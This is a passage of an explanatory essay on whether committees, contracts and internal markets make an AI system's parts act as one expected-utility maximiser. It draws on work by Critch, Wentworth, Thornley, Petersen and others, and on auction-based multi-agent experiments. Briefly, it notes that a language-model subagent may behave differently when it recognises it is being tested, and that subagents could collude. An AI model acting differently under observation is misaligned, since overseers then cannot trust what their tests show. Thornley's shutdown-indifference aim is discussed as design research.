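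Critch's own example shows that no fixed weights can do as well. Two people own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. One owner is 90% sure that the robot's camera will show the cake with a red tint, and the other is 90% sure that the tint will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever predicted the tint correctly, each owner expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum will split the cake, for 20 each, if both weights are between one third and two thirds. With more unequal weights, it gives one owner the whole cake whatever the tint. (At exactly one third it can mix these two policies, which still leaves one owner with an expectation of at most 20.)

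Over a long period, these adjustments can leave one party with almost all the influence. If the daily forecasts of rain stay at 0.8 and 0.4, six rainy days out of ten move the weights from 1:1 to 64:81, while ten out of ten move them to 1,024:1. When one part keeps forecasting better than the others, the system will end up behaving much like a single maximiser with that part's goals. This is a strange way to acquire goals, because forecasting the weather well has no bearing on whether a part's goals are worth pursuing. Critch acknowledges that the result is a little counterintuitive, but parties who rejected it would be turning down an agreement they both preferred.

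The result depends on the strong assumption that the parties know each other's forecasts and still disagree. Subagents that disagree only because they have read different files do not meet it. Pitis recommends working to agree on probabilities, since a deal based on the parties' own forecasts can do worse than one based on better information. If the subagents' forecasts converge, later observations will stop moving the weights, but the effect of earlier bets will remain.

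### Can one set of beliefs represent everyone?

Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved in 1989 that if two agents differ in both their probabilities and their utility functions, no compromise expected-utility maximiser can respect every preference they share. The only expected-utility maximisers that do are the two agents themselves, so replacing both with a single maximiser that meets this condition gives one of them its way on everything.

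The cake example gives some idea of why. Both owners prefer the bet on the tint to an equal split. Consider a compromise agent that gives a red tint probability *r* and puts weight *w* on the owner who expects red. It values the bet at

30 × [*rw* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*)]

and the equal split at 20. Whatever *r* is, the expression in square brackets cannot exceed the larger of *w* and 1 − *w*. The compromise agent can therefore prefer the bet only if one owner has more than two thirds of the weight. An agent that weighted them equally would value the bet at 15 and choose the split that neither owner wants. Respecting the owners' shared preferences about other bets would require still more unequal weights.

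Later work has closed off several ways around this problem. According to *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, the conditions for a compromise are still very restrictive if the value of a prize can depend on circumstances, as an umbrella is worth more in the rain. Another proposal is to give the compromise agent a range of probabilities and let it leave some options unranked. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, studies a general version in which people regard some probabilities as more plausible than others. If no single set of probabilities is among the most plausible for everyone, the compromise has to give at least one person no weight at all, even if everyone's views are very similar.

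*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds the requirement that the group never favour one option over another unless at least one member does. Under both requirements, the group can respect all its members only if they share one set of probabilities.

A more promising way out is to respect unanimous preferences only when the members agree on the odds, a condition that *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) discusses. This rules out the bet on the cake, which the owners want only because they disagree about the tint. As with the earlier bet on the patch, parts that serve one purpose lose nothing under this condition.

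But owners with separate goals would be giving up an arrangement they both want. Critch's robot can honour the bet because it does not have one set of beliefs and one fixed score. Critch shows that the robot's policy is also the best policy for an imaginary agent that is unsure which owner is right about the world, and assumes that this owner is also right about what to value. We can therefore call the robot a single maximiser, but only by inventing a link between facts and goals that neither owner believes in.

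### When some parts are more patient

Parts can also disagree about how much the future matters. A discount factor is the value today of one unit of benefit that arrives one period later. Suppose the system gives equal weight to two parts with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. To the system, a unit that arrives after one period is worth (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.70 today, and one that arrives after two periods is worth (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53. The system's discount factor is therefore 0.70 for the first period and 0.53/0.70, or about 0.757, for the second.

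This leads to preference reversals. Offered 10 units tomorrow or 14 the day after, the system prefers to wait, since 14 × 0.757 is 10.6. If it weights the parts equally again tomorrow, it will value the 14 units at only 9.8 and prefer the 10. An outsider could charge a small fee today to swap the 10 units for the 14, and another tomorrow to swap them back. The system would end up with its original 10 units, less two fees. A committee would avoid this loss, because the impatient part values 14 units a day later at only 7 and would veto the first swap.

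Pitis uses the same two discount factors to model procrastination. Each day of play gives 0.5 to a part with a discount factor of 0.5, and each day of work gives 0.3 to a part with a discount factor of 0.9. Working every day has a total value of 3.00, while playing today and working from tomorrow has a value of 3.20, so the system plays today. It faces the same choice every day and therefore plays forever, which has a total value of only 1.00.

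Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that if the members of a group share the same stream of benefits but have different discount factors, any method of combining their utilities that respects unanimous preferences is either time-inconsistent or a dictatorship. Voting doesn't solve the problem, because it can produce cycles. In the experiments in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014), people chose on behalf of groups with mixed discount factors. Three quarters of them made present-biased choices, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent.

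Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that the theorem assumes the group evaluates the future the same way at every date. A group can keep to its plans if it multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor after every period. In the example, the weights go from 1:1 to 0.9:0.5, or about 64% and 36%. Tomorrow's discount factor is then 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.5, which is about 0.757, as the system planned. Millner and Heal also object that the experiments collected choices at only one date, so the results could not show whether anyone would abandon a plan later.

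Private ownership can produce this shift in weights without anyone calculating it. Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune. Ada is impatient and spends much of hers within ten years. A planner who insisted on equal weights at every date would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. If the twins keep what they own, Bertha's share of the remaining wealth grows. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the patient part's weight is about 357 times the impatient part's after ten periods, so the patient part has nearly all the influence. The system's discount factor has moved from 0.70 to almost 0.9, even though the system has followed one plan throughout.

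A system whose weights change by a rule fixed in advance carries out a consistent plan, so a moving rate is not by itself evidence of waste. The robot's owners and the twins can both fix such a rule. In the market for peppers and mushrooms, no plan governs the weights, because they depend on which trader happens to make each sale.

### An agent with preferences about who gets what

Soares argues instead that a market may look inconsistent only because we describe its options too coarsely. "The market gains 20 peppers and loses ten mushrooms" covers two outcomes, one in which Alice makes the trade and one in which Bob does. An agent could reasonably value these differently. On this view, the market may be an agent with preferences about how goods are distributed among its members, and the hidden state is part of the outcome.

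This removes the apparent contradiction between the market that sells at 1.38 and the market that buys. But an expected-utility maximiser would also have to rank the distributions against each other, and Alice and Bob's market has no preference between giving ten more peppers to Alice and giving them to Bob. Wentworth answers that without such a ranking, the market can pass up gains just as the committee with the test runs did. Alice would block a trade that took one pepper from her and gave Bob two mushrooms, and Bob would block a trade that took those mushrooms from him and gave Alice three peppers.

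Soares replies that capable traders would accept both offers, after which Alice would have two extra peppers and could give Bob one. He grants that their utility functions alone do not determine how to split the gain, so they would also need some idea of what each considers fair. Each must also accept a trade that is bad for them on its own, so they would need a binding contract in which they waive their vetoes.

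## Whether contracts among the parts turn them into one maximiser

If Alice and Bob accept both of Soares's offers and Alice then gives Bob a pepper, each ends up with one more pepper. But after the first trade, Bob has two extra mushrooms and must give them up for that single pepper. If a mushroom is worth a pepper to him, he would rather keep them. If the offers come in the opposite order, Alice has three extra peppers after the first trade and would have to give up two of them to complete the deal. In either order, whoever is ahead after the first trade has a reason to stop, so both need to commit themselves before the first offer arrives.

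With such a commitment, they may not need a side payment. Soares imagines an offer that is equally likely to give Alice $1,000,000 and take $1 from Bob, or to give Bob $1,000,000 and take $1 from Alice. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever comes, each expects to gain $499,999.50, even if they can't share the money afterwards.

Wentworth objects that no such reasoning will lead the pancreas and the thalamus to make side deals over the body's energy. Soares grants that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding being drained of resources, but his claim is about parts capable enough to notice the gain and commit to a deal.

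### The pizza contract

Soares's argument changed Wentworth's mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, withdraw the earlier view that a committee with incomplete preferences need not be doing anything wrong, and argue that its members have an incentive to sign a contract that fills in the gaps. In their example, two people called David and John share a pizza and have these utilities:

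| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David hold one pizza at a time and receive a few random offers to swap it for another. They accept a swap only if both prefer the new pizza. John therefore vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

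Wentworth and Lorell call preferences *strongly incomplete* when the system ranks one option above another but cannot rank some third option, here anchovy, against either. No single score fits this pattern, because anchovy would need the same score as both mushroom and pepperoni, whose scores must differ. If pepperoni and anchovy were the only unranked pair, however, the system could give both the same score and keep whichever it had. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a finite set of options without any strongly incomplete triple can always be scored this way.

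Under the contract, John agrees to stop vetoing swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees to stop vetoing swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Whether both gain depends on how often each swap is offered, so the contract may need to set the probability that each man gives up his veto.

Suppose there are 100 runs with one offer each. In 20 of them, the pair holds mushroom and is offered anchovy. In another 40, the pair holds anchovy and is offered pepperoni. If John always waives his veto and David waives his half the time, 20 runs move from mushroom to anchovy and 20 move from anchovy to pepperoni. The number of runs ending with anchovy doesn't change, so in effect 20 runs shift from mushroom to pepperoni. Each man values that shift at one point, so each gains an average of 0.2 points per run.

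Other versions of the contract divide the gain differently. If John always waives his veto, the results are:

| How often David waives his veto | David's gain per run | John's gain per run |
|---|---|---|
| never | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| 25% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 62.5% | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| always | 0 | 0.60 |

Both men gain from any version in which David waives his veto more than a quarter of the time but not always.

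All of these versions are consistent with maximising a single score that counts David's utility twice and John's once. Cheese scores 0, mushroom 4, pepperoni 7, anchovy 7 and sausage 12. An agent maximising this score would always swap mushroom for anchovy and would be indifferent between anchovy and pepperoni, so it could let a coin decide. In general, when parts share the same forecasts and can randomise, every efficient agreement maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. A committee that signs such an agreement behaves like a single expected-utility maximiser, at least towards the offers that the contract covers.

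Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only a utility maximiser is stable, because any system with strongly incomplete preferences could gain from a further contract among its parts, and only a breakdown in bargaining would prevent that contract. Most economists deny that real markets have a representative agent. Wentworth and Lorell reply that if markets lack one, a broker should be able to earn a fee by arranging the missing contracts.

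### What the contract takes for granted

David and John think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge the inconsistency and reply that a designer, or a training process, could set the preferences of a short-sighted system in advance. Many AI products fit this description, with a developer writing the rules for subagents that see only their current task. But then the developer, not the subagents, has the incentive to fill the gaps.

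If the two men do think ahead when they trade, they will also value a pizza for what they can get in exchange for it. Suppose many vegetarians are offering sausage pizzas for mushroom ones. Both men may want to hold mushroom while several offers remain, but only John prefers it to anchovy once there are none left. News about the number of vegetarians also changes the value of a mushroom pizza. Wentworth and Lorell therefore suggest that the contract should commit the parts to a policy instead of a fixed ranking of pizzas. The policy would specify what to do at each time and after each piece of news, which would make the contract much longer.

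Different forecasts can prevent a contract. Suppose John expects 40 offers of anchovy for mushroom and 20 offers of pepperoni for anchovy in every 100 runs, while David expects 10 and 40. If both always waive their vetoes, John expects to break even and David expects to lose 0.2 per run. No pair of waiver probabilities is acceptable to both, because John will sign only if David waives his veto more often than John does, and David will sign only if he waives his less than half as often as John.

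They could still make the deal by adding a bet, as Wentworth and Lorell suggest. David could promise to compensate John if offers of anchovy turn out to be common, which John expects and David doubts. But such bets make the system less like a single maximiser. Like the owners of Critch's robot, the parts would be relying on two sets of forecasts, and whichever part predicted better would gain influence.

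### A rule that looks ahead

Thornley replied to Wentworth and Lorell that the loss comes from the short-sighted veto rule and not from the gaps themselves. He proposed the Caprice Rule instead. A system that follows it rules out any sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to a result at least as good on each of its utility functions and better on at least one. It then chooses arbitrarily among the remaining sequences.

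Suppose the system holds mushroom and knows it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, so it could end up with any of the three. Pepperoni beats mushroom on both utility functions, so the rule forbids keeping the mushroom. The system may stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni. Either way it avoids the loss, and its preferences remain incomplete because it still has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

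Thornley wants such gaps to persist for a practical reason. He hopes to design AI systems that have no preference between being shut down and continuing to run, and so never use resources to influence which happens. This would be much harder if the systems had complete preferences.

However, the Caprice Rule is meant for a single decision-maker, and a committee would have to agree to adopt it. John gets 2 from mushroom, 1 from anchovy and 3 from pepperoni. If the system stops at anchovy half the time, he expects 2 and gains nothing by letting the first swap through. If it stops there more often, he expects less than 2. John will want a contract that guarantees something about the arbitrary choice before he gives up his veto.

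Wentworth answered Thornley that a system may think ahead and still not know which trades it will be able to make. When somebody offers David and John anchovy for their mushroom, they cannot be sure that anyone will later offer pepperoni. Thornley replied that the system can treat the first swap as a gamble and check whether it prefers that gamble to what it has.

He illustrates this with a choice of career by someone whose exchange rate between love and money is imprecise. Love counts for between 40% and 60%, and money for the rest. A job in accounting scores 0 for love and 10 for money, the same job with a raise scores 0 and 11, and a career in music scores 10 and 0. Suppose the person can give up the accounting job for a gamble with a 90% chance of the music career and a 10% chance of the better-paid accounting job. The gamble's expected scores are 9 for love and 1.1 for money. If love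 counts for 60%, the gamble is worth 5.84 and the present job 4. If love counts for 40%, the gamble is worth 4.26 and the present job 6. The person has no settled preference between the two, and can turn the gamble down without choosing anything worse by their own standards.

Thornley gives a reason to doubt that refusing the gamble is foolish, even though it never leads to a result that the person ranks below the present job and sometimes leads to one they rank above it. A principle requiring people to prefer every gamble of this kind would make their preferences circular. They would have to prefer music to a coin toss between slightly worse music and slightly better accounting, and that coin toss to accounting. They would also have to prefer accounting to a coin toss between slightly worse accounting and slightly better music, and this second coin toss to music.

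A system that doesn't foresee a trade may miss a gain, but Thornley compares this to failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won. The system never learns what it missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change. A designer who could foresee the trades might change the system, though this doesn't always help. Suppose two sequences of offers are equally likely. A system that chooses A over B misses an improved version of A in the first sequence, and one that chooses B misses an improved version of B in the second. However often the system chooses A, it misses an improvement half the time. If the first sequence has a 60% chance, always choosing B reduces the misses to 40%, and only foresight can reduce them further.

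Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses sequences of damaging trades to defend every axiom of expected utility theory, including completeness. He also argues against escaping such sequences by making a plan and sticking to it. *There are no coherence theorems* emphasises that arguments of this type always depend on assumptions about how agents choose. Thornley accepts the criticism of planning for agents with circular preferences, because such an agent must at some point take an option it likes less if it sticks to a plan. An agent with gaps in its preferences never has to, because the plan only settles choices on which it had no preference.

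Wentworth's most damaging observation is that in all of Thornley's examples the agent would lose nothing by completing its preferences. Thornley agrees this is a problem and says he has not solved it. An agent with foresight is under no pressure to fill the gaps in its preferences, but it also has no reason to resist if training or a developer fills them.

### Better odds without a better outcome

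David and John's contract improves the overall odds, even though it never replaces a mushroom pizza with a pepperoni one in any single run. It replaces mushroom with anchovy in 20 runs and anchovy with pepperoni in 20 others, and the committee had no preference about either change.

Philosophers disagree about whether this counts as an improvement. Under Stochastic Dominance, we must prefer one gamble to another if it gives us the same chances of outcomes that we prefer. This principle favours the contract, which turns the chance of a mushroom pizza into an equal chance of a pepperoni one. Under Statewise Maximality, we need not rank a gamble below its rival if the gamble is certain not to give us an outcome we like less than the one its rival would have given. This principle permits the system to carry on without a contract, since a contract would not have made any single run end in something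 the system ranks higher. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) defends Stochastic Dominance in cases like this one.

David and John do not need to settle the dispute, because each has a complete utility function and expects to gain 0.2 per run. The dispute does affect a single agent that has gaps in its preferences and no parts to represent either side. The argument from contracts is therefore stronger for composite systems than for the agents Thornley has in mind.

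### Petersen's theorems

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) turned Thornley's reply into a set of theorems about a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each step, an agent that follows this rule may choose any plan that it doesn't rank below another plan that is still available or was available earlier. Petersen proves that such an agent never follows a plan that it ranks below another available plan, even when chance affects the results. The theorems hold for decision problems of any finite size, which answers part of Wentworth's complaint that Thornley's examples are too small. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) takes the result to mean that a rational agent need not be representable as an expected-utility maximiser.

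Petersen also asks whether an agent that keeps following the rule will gradually fill in its gaps. Petersen argues that it will not if it knows which choices may come. If it keeps meeting options it had never considered, some gaps may close, but others always remain. For example, an agent may be able to compare different amounts of one kind of option but not options of different kinds. Its earlier choices may limit it to the best option of each kind, but the choice between kinds stays open. Petersen acknowledges that the argument about known choices is conceptual, not a formal proof, and that the results about new options leave out chance events.

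In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that the rule merely completes the agent's preferences at the start. The agent picks a plan, and from then on it acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen replied that no single score predicts what the agent will do next time. Suppose it has no preference between A and B, or between improved versions of them, A+ and B+. Offered A, A+ and B, it might choose B today and A+ tomorrow. Equal scores for B and A+ would explain this, but then the agent would have to choose B+ over A+, and it might not.

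The strength of this reply depends on the system. If it carries out one long plan, an observer sees one sequence of choices, and some utility function will usually fit it. If a developer launches a new copy of a subagent for every task, each copy can settle its gaps differently, and an observer who compares many copies will find no single function that fits all their choices.

Petersen's theorems do not rule out collusion among the members of a committee. Petersen points out that a group of subagents with different goals differs from one agent with incomplete preferences, and that collusion looks like the main initial obstacle to building lasting preference gaps out of subagents. Wentworth suspects the two cases are equivalent, so that a single agent would commit itself to whatever deal its imaginary subagents would strike, but he says he has never worked through the mathematics.

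### Why bargaining can fail

If the parts of a composite system have an incentive to contract, whether they become one maximiser depends on whether they can reach an agreement. Wentworth and Lorell mention bargaining breakdown only as the remaining exception, but economists have found that it is common even among rational people.

One cause is private information. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and either valuation could be the higher one, no procedure can guarantee every beneficial trade. The theorem assumes that both are free to walk away and that no outsider subsidises them. Suppose the value of a test run to A and its value to B are independent, and each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40,000 tokens. Even the best procedure will then miss every trade that would gain less than 10,000 tokens. The average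 gain is 5,625 tokens per meeting, compared with 6,667 if every beneficial trade happened.

That is still 84% of the possible gain, and the missed swaps are the least valuable ones. An orchestrator could secure those too by subsidising them from its own budget. The subsidy would have to average 6,667 tokens per meeting, as much as the swaps are worth, but these tokens would stay inside the system.

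Contracts also take work to write. A system with 100 possible states has 4,950 pairs of states to rank, without counting how the rankings should change with time and news. Completing the preferences may also require a calculation that nobody can carry out. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a 2022 result by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, agents cannot feasibly compute choices that satisfy the axioms of rationality and must settle for approximations. And the parts may care about the procedure itself. If David's dislike of letting a coin decide his dinner exceeds 0.2 per run, he will not sign the 50% contract.

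Somebody has to enforce the contract after the parts sign it. Wentworth and Lorell have the parts draw the random numbers once, when they sign. In the worked example, David loses his veto if the coin comes up heads and keeps it if it comes up tails. After heads, John gains 0.6 per run and David breaks even. After tails, David gains 0.4 and John loses 0.2 compared with having no contract. John has then lost a fair bet, so he would do better by taking back his veto. Unless something stops John from doing that, David has no reason to trust the contract in the first place.

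The parts must also agree on how to divide the gain. Soares thinks one fair division gives each party a result halfway between their best and worst acceptable deals. For David and John, this means David waives his veto 62.5% of the time. Under the rule that keeps the amount of anchovy constant, he waives it 50% of the time. Both rules seem reasonable, but one favours David and the other favours John, so each can defend the rule he prefers.

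Disagreements of this kind get worse as the number of parts grows, because each part with a veto can refuse its consent until it gets more. If ten parts must all agree to a change that would gain 30,000 tokens, and each demands 5,000 to agree, the demands total 50,000 and the change does not happen.

### When parts can read each other's code

Parts made of software can sometimes inspect or copy each other, which people cannot do, and this helps most with enforcing contracts. If a part's veto is a few lines of a program, the other parts can check that those lines are gone before giving up anything themselves. The parts could also hand control to a new program they have written together, such as one that maximises twice David's utility plus John's. None of the original parts would then have a veto to take back, as long as they could not alter the new program later.

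Inspection also reduces the problem of private information. If B can run a copy of A and see which prices it accepts, A gains nothing by exaggerating, and the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem no longer applies. Inspection is less reliable for parts built from language models, because nobody can read the billions of numbers inside a model like a contract. Running a copy shows only how it responds in the situations B tests, and the copy may behave differently if it recognises the test.

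Copying also reduces the drafting work per subagent, since thousands of identical subagents can use the same contract. But the contract still has to cover just as many situations, and infeasible calculations remain infeasible. Any differences in forecasts also remain, unless the parts accept each other's evidence.

Readable code helps least with dividing the gain, and may make agreement harder, because it makes threats as credible as promises. Suppose John's program visibly rejects any contract in which David waives his veto less than 90% of the time. David's best response is to accept, even though he then gains only 0.04 per run. But David could have first written a program that visibly rejects any contract in which he waives his veto more than 30% of the time, which would leave John with the same 0.04. If both programs are already running when they meet, John and David will never sign a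 contract, and the vetoes will stay in place.

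## Experiments with markets built inside AI systems

Since the 1980s, researchers have built AI systems whose parts trade in a market. The parts pay each other as they go, whereas a contract would have to settle in advance what each will do. In most of these systems, the parts bid for the right to act on a task. The winner does some of the work, then sells the half-finished task to whichever part bids most for the next step.

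The main question is whether a market inside an AI system brings the system's parts to a common rate for compute. It also matters whether the parts have different goals or all earn their money from one source. If there is only one source, the market mainly needs to reveal what each part can do and at what cost.

### The bucket brigade and the Hayek machine

John Holland proposed the bucket brigade in 1985 to reward the early steps of a long task when only the last step earns anything. According to *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020), the winning bidder at each step pays its bid to the winner of the previous step. A bidder therefore profits when it leaves the task in a state for which the next winner will pay more than the bidder did.

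Holland's system had a flaw, according to Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*. Many parts were active at once and usually shared any reward, so a part could make money by being active at the right moment, even if its action did harm. Their own system, the Hayek machine, avoids this by having a single owner at any time. (Its name refers to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices combine knowledge scattered among many people.)

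Each part of the Hayek machine is a small program with some money. It simulates its own actions, estimates how much the resulting state would be worth, and bids that amount or all its money, whichever is less. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner, acts, and collects any reward along with the next winner's bid. Rich parts create mutated copies of themselves, and parts that fall below their starting capital disappear. Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* describes the first version, in which the price of using a part came to estimate the future reward from using it.

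Baum and Durdanovic built the economy on two principles. The first is that money is conserved, so whatever one part pays, another receives, and payments among the parts cancel out. The second is that property is secure, so an owner can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs nothing because the owner pays itself. As long as the other parts make only profitable deals, a new part can earn money only by increasing the reward the whole system receives from outside.

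They tested the machine on Blocks World, a puzzle in which the system must copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time among three other stacks. It earned a reward only if it declared itself finished when the copy was perfect. With a built-in function that counted correct blocks, the best run solved almost 90% of problems with 200-block stacks, while competing methods solved stacks of at most eight. Hundreds of parts acted in sequence, with some clearing away wrong blocks, most adding correct ones, and a few specialising in declaring the job done. Without the counting function, the machine still solved stacks of about 50 blocks. It also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube.

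Breaking either principle ruined these results. When money could appear from nowhere, the parts learned to collect it without solving hard problems. In other runs, the winner of each auction was chosen at random, with higher bids more likely to win, so owners could no longer refuse to sell. Baum and Durdanovic report that these runs never got beyond six blocks, even with the counting function.

The machine also charged every part the same small tax for each instruction it ran. The researchers set this internal price for compute themselves, and they had to keep it tiny because the economy collapsed into essentially random parts if money drained away too quickly. The tax favoured economical programs, but a uniform charge does not guarantee that one more instruction would have been equally useful in each.

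### Honest bids and duplicate parts

None of this early work proved that profit-seeking parts would find the best way to do a task. Chang and colleagues proved this for second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder in a single such auction has no reason to misstate what the item is worth to it, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays.

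Suppose each part bids the total reward the system can expect if that part acts now and the best part acts at every later step. The highest bidder is then always the right part to act. Chang and colleagues prove that these bids form a Nash equilibrium, meaning no part can gain by changing its bid alone.

In Chang and colleagues' basic scheme, the seller receives the highest bid but the buyer pays the second-highest, so the system creates money. A part that expects to win can also bid an enormous sum without paying more, which makes the previous step look far more valuable than it is. Chang and colleagues solve this by including at least two copies of every part. Identical parts make identical bids in the equilibrium, so the two highest bids are equal and the payments balance.

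The theorem doesn't guarantee that parts which are still learning will reach this equilibrium. Suppose a task is worth 1 to one part and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids nothing. The first part wins and pays nothing, even though the task is worth more to the second. The second could win only by paying 100, so neither would gain by changing its bid. Duplicates make such outcomes less likely by giving each part a close competitor.

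In one experiment, the parts could move a system left or right along a row of six positions, with a reward of 0.8 at the right-hand end. The system failed to learn the best route without duplicate parts under any of the three payment rules that Chang and colleagues tried. With duplicates, it learned fastest when the buyer paid the seller the second-highest bid. When the seller received more than the buyer paid, the part that moved the system left outbid the part that moved it right, even with duplicates. The experiment couldn't show whether the parts valued compute equally, because they all earned from the same reward and there was no penalty for moving.

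### How a reward flows back along a chain

*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated translation market. Suppose a customer will pay $1 to have a French text translated into Korean. The cheapest route goes through Spanish and then English, with the first two translations costing one cent each and the last costing two.

Suppose every translator has an identical rival and must therefore bid the full value of the text. We can work out the prices by starting from the customer's dollar:

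| Translation | Income from the result | Cost | Price paid for the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean | $1.00 | $0.02 | $0.98 |
| Spanish to English | $0.98 | $0.01 | $0.97 |
| French to Spanish | $0.97 | $0.01 | $0.96 |

The first translator pays 96 cents to the platform that listed the job, which is the dollar minus four cents of costs, and all three translators break even. Another translator could go directly from French to English at a cost of 50 cents and resell the English text for 98 cents. It can therefore bid at most 48 cents for the French text, and it loses the auction. The auction selects the cheaper route even though each translator needs only its own costs and the price at which it can resell the text.

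If the rivals are weaker, the winners can keep some of the money. Suppose each winner bids 10% less than the text is worth to it. The English text then sells for 88 cents, the Spanish for 78 and the French for 70. The translators keep about 26 cents between them, and the platform's income falls by the same amount.

Now suppose that only one translator can turn English into Korean. Since nobody else wants the English text, that translator offers one cent for it. The Spanish-to-English translator would have to spend a cent to earn that cent, so a Spanish text is worth nothing to it, and the first translator would lose money producing one. Nobody therefore produces the English text, and its only buyer earns nothing either.

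### Markets without identical competitors

Gemp and colleagues consider exact duplicates unrealistic. Competition between duplicates drives profits to zero, so their owners have no reason to take part, and no owner would want to create a rival to its own product. This objection is strong for a marketplace that connects different companies, but weaker for a composite system with one developer, who can run two copies of a subagent without needing either to make a profit.

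To see how much competition a market needs, Gemp and colleagues compared three types of auction in the translation task. With only one translator for each step, all three had serious problems:

- In a second-price auction, the sole buyer paid nothing, and the platform had to make up the difference. For a single Spanish text, this could be 88 cents.
- When the seller received only what the buyer paid, it received nothing.
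- In a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, the sole buyer learned to bid almost nothing.

Without a subsidy, the earlier translators could not cover their costs and went bankrupt. This left other steps with a single buyer, and the failure spread until the market collapsed. Adding competitors with somewhat different costs restored the cheap route and left the winners with a profit.

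The later experiments used first-price auctions by default, because these need no subsidy and pass more money back than the second option. But bidders in a first-price auction have to learn how far below their valuation they can bid, and the results depended heavily on how they learned. Gemp and colleagues tried four learning methods. The most reliable, mirror descent, lowers the bid a little after each win and raises it after each loss. Thompson sampling draws its bid at random around its estimate of the lowest winning bid, so it loses half its auctions even when the estimate is right. With two competitors per step, these losses often broke the chain. A third method chose the bid with the highest expected profit, but it stopped experimenting too early. Thompson sampling and the third method both worked with four competitors per step, as did the fourth, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm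 called PPO.

Gemp and colleagues then built markets from language models. In one, the parts search four separate databases for evidence about invented corporate scandals. In another, based on a test called HotpotQA, they must find the two relevant paragraphs among ten. The comparison is with central control, where one model decides what to look up and when to answer:

| System | Scandals: success | Scandals: cost per task | HotpotQA: success | HotpotQA: cost per task |
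|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market of small models | 73.4% | 0.10¢ | 85.0% | 0.34¢ |
| Central control, same small model | 48.4% | 0.03¢ | 84.8% | 0.04¢ |
| Central control, larger model | 78.8% | 1.06¢ | 91.2% | 1.68¢ |

The market did much better than the same model under central control on the first task and matched it on the second. The larger model was more accurate on both tasks but cost five to ten times as much as the market. On HotpotQA, the market was as accurate as the small model working alone but cost about eight times as much.

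These markets rely on a central "assessor", a language model that rates how useful each part would be at each step. On HotpotQA, the assessor accounted for about 94% of the market's cost. The bidders had also trained on earlier tasks, while the central controller had only its instructions. Some of the market's advantage may therefore come from this training and the assessor's ratings. The bidding still mattered, because a market with the same assessor but PPO bidders solved only 40% of the scandal tasks.

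*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) also tests how much prices matter. It rebuilds the Hayek machine with language models, but each part's bid stays fixed for its whole life. A new part bids slightly more than its current competitors, which guarantees it one trial. After that, it makes money or goes bankrupt, and the system replaces bankrupt parts with altered versions. Because bids cannot adjust, any improvement has to come from replacing parts.

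On a set of mathematics problems, a market of small 2024 models limited to short answers averaged 43.9% over several runs, below the 51.9% scored by a single model without that limit. In its best run, the market improved from 15.9% to 57.0%. On chip design, the market did better than a single model, with an average energy-delay score of 39.3 compared with 43.1 (lower is better). When Qi and colleagues raised the regular charge on each part, or changed the size of the rewards, average accuracy in mathematics fell to between 39.0% and 41.8%. Like the Hayek machine, this economy depended on its designers choosing suitable amounts.

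### Models that misjudge their own costs

In all these markets, a good bid depends on an accurate estimate of what a part can do. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) tested whether language models can make such estimates about themselves. They gave six models 93 real software problems and asked each model, before it started, how likely it was to succeed and how many tokens it would use. The table compares these forecasts with the results. It also shows each model's average profit per task in a simulated auction, and what it would have earned if it had correctly predicted which tasks it could solve.

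| Model | Success: stated / actual | Tokens: estimated / actual | Profit: realised / full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% / 80.6% | 14,774 / 35,820 | $0.080 / $0.260 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% / 77.4% | 18,333 / 53,085 | $0.064 / $0.288 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% / 80.6% | 1,801 / 55,969 | $0.303 / $0.391 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% / 80.6% | 2,909 / 25,036 | $0.006 / $0.385 |
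| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% / 79.6% | 2,647 / 3,970 | $0.007 / $0.227 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% / 75.3% | 2,595 / 28,276 | $0.050 / $0.375 |

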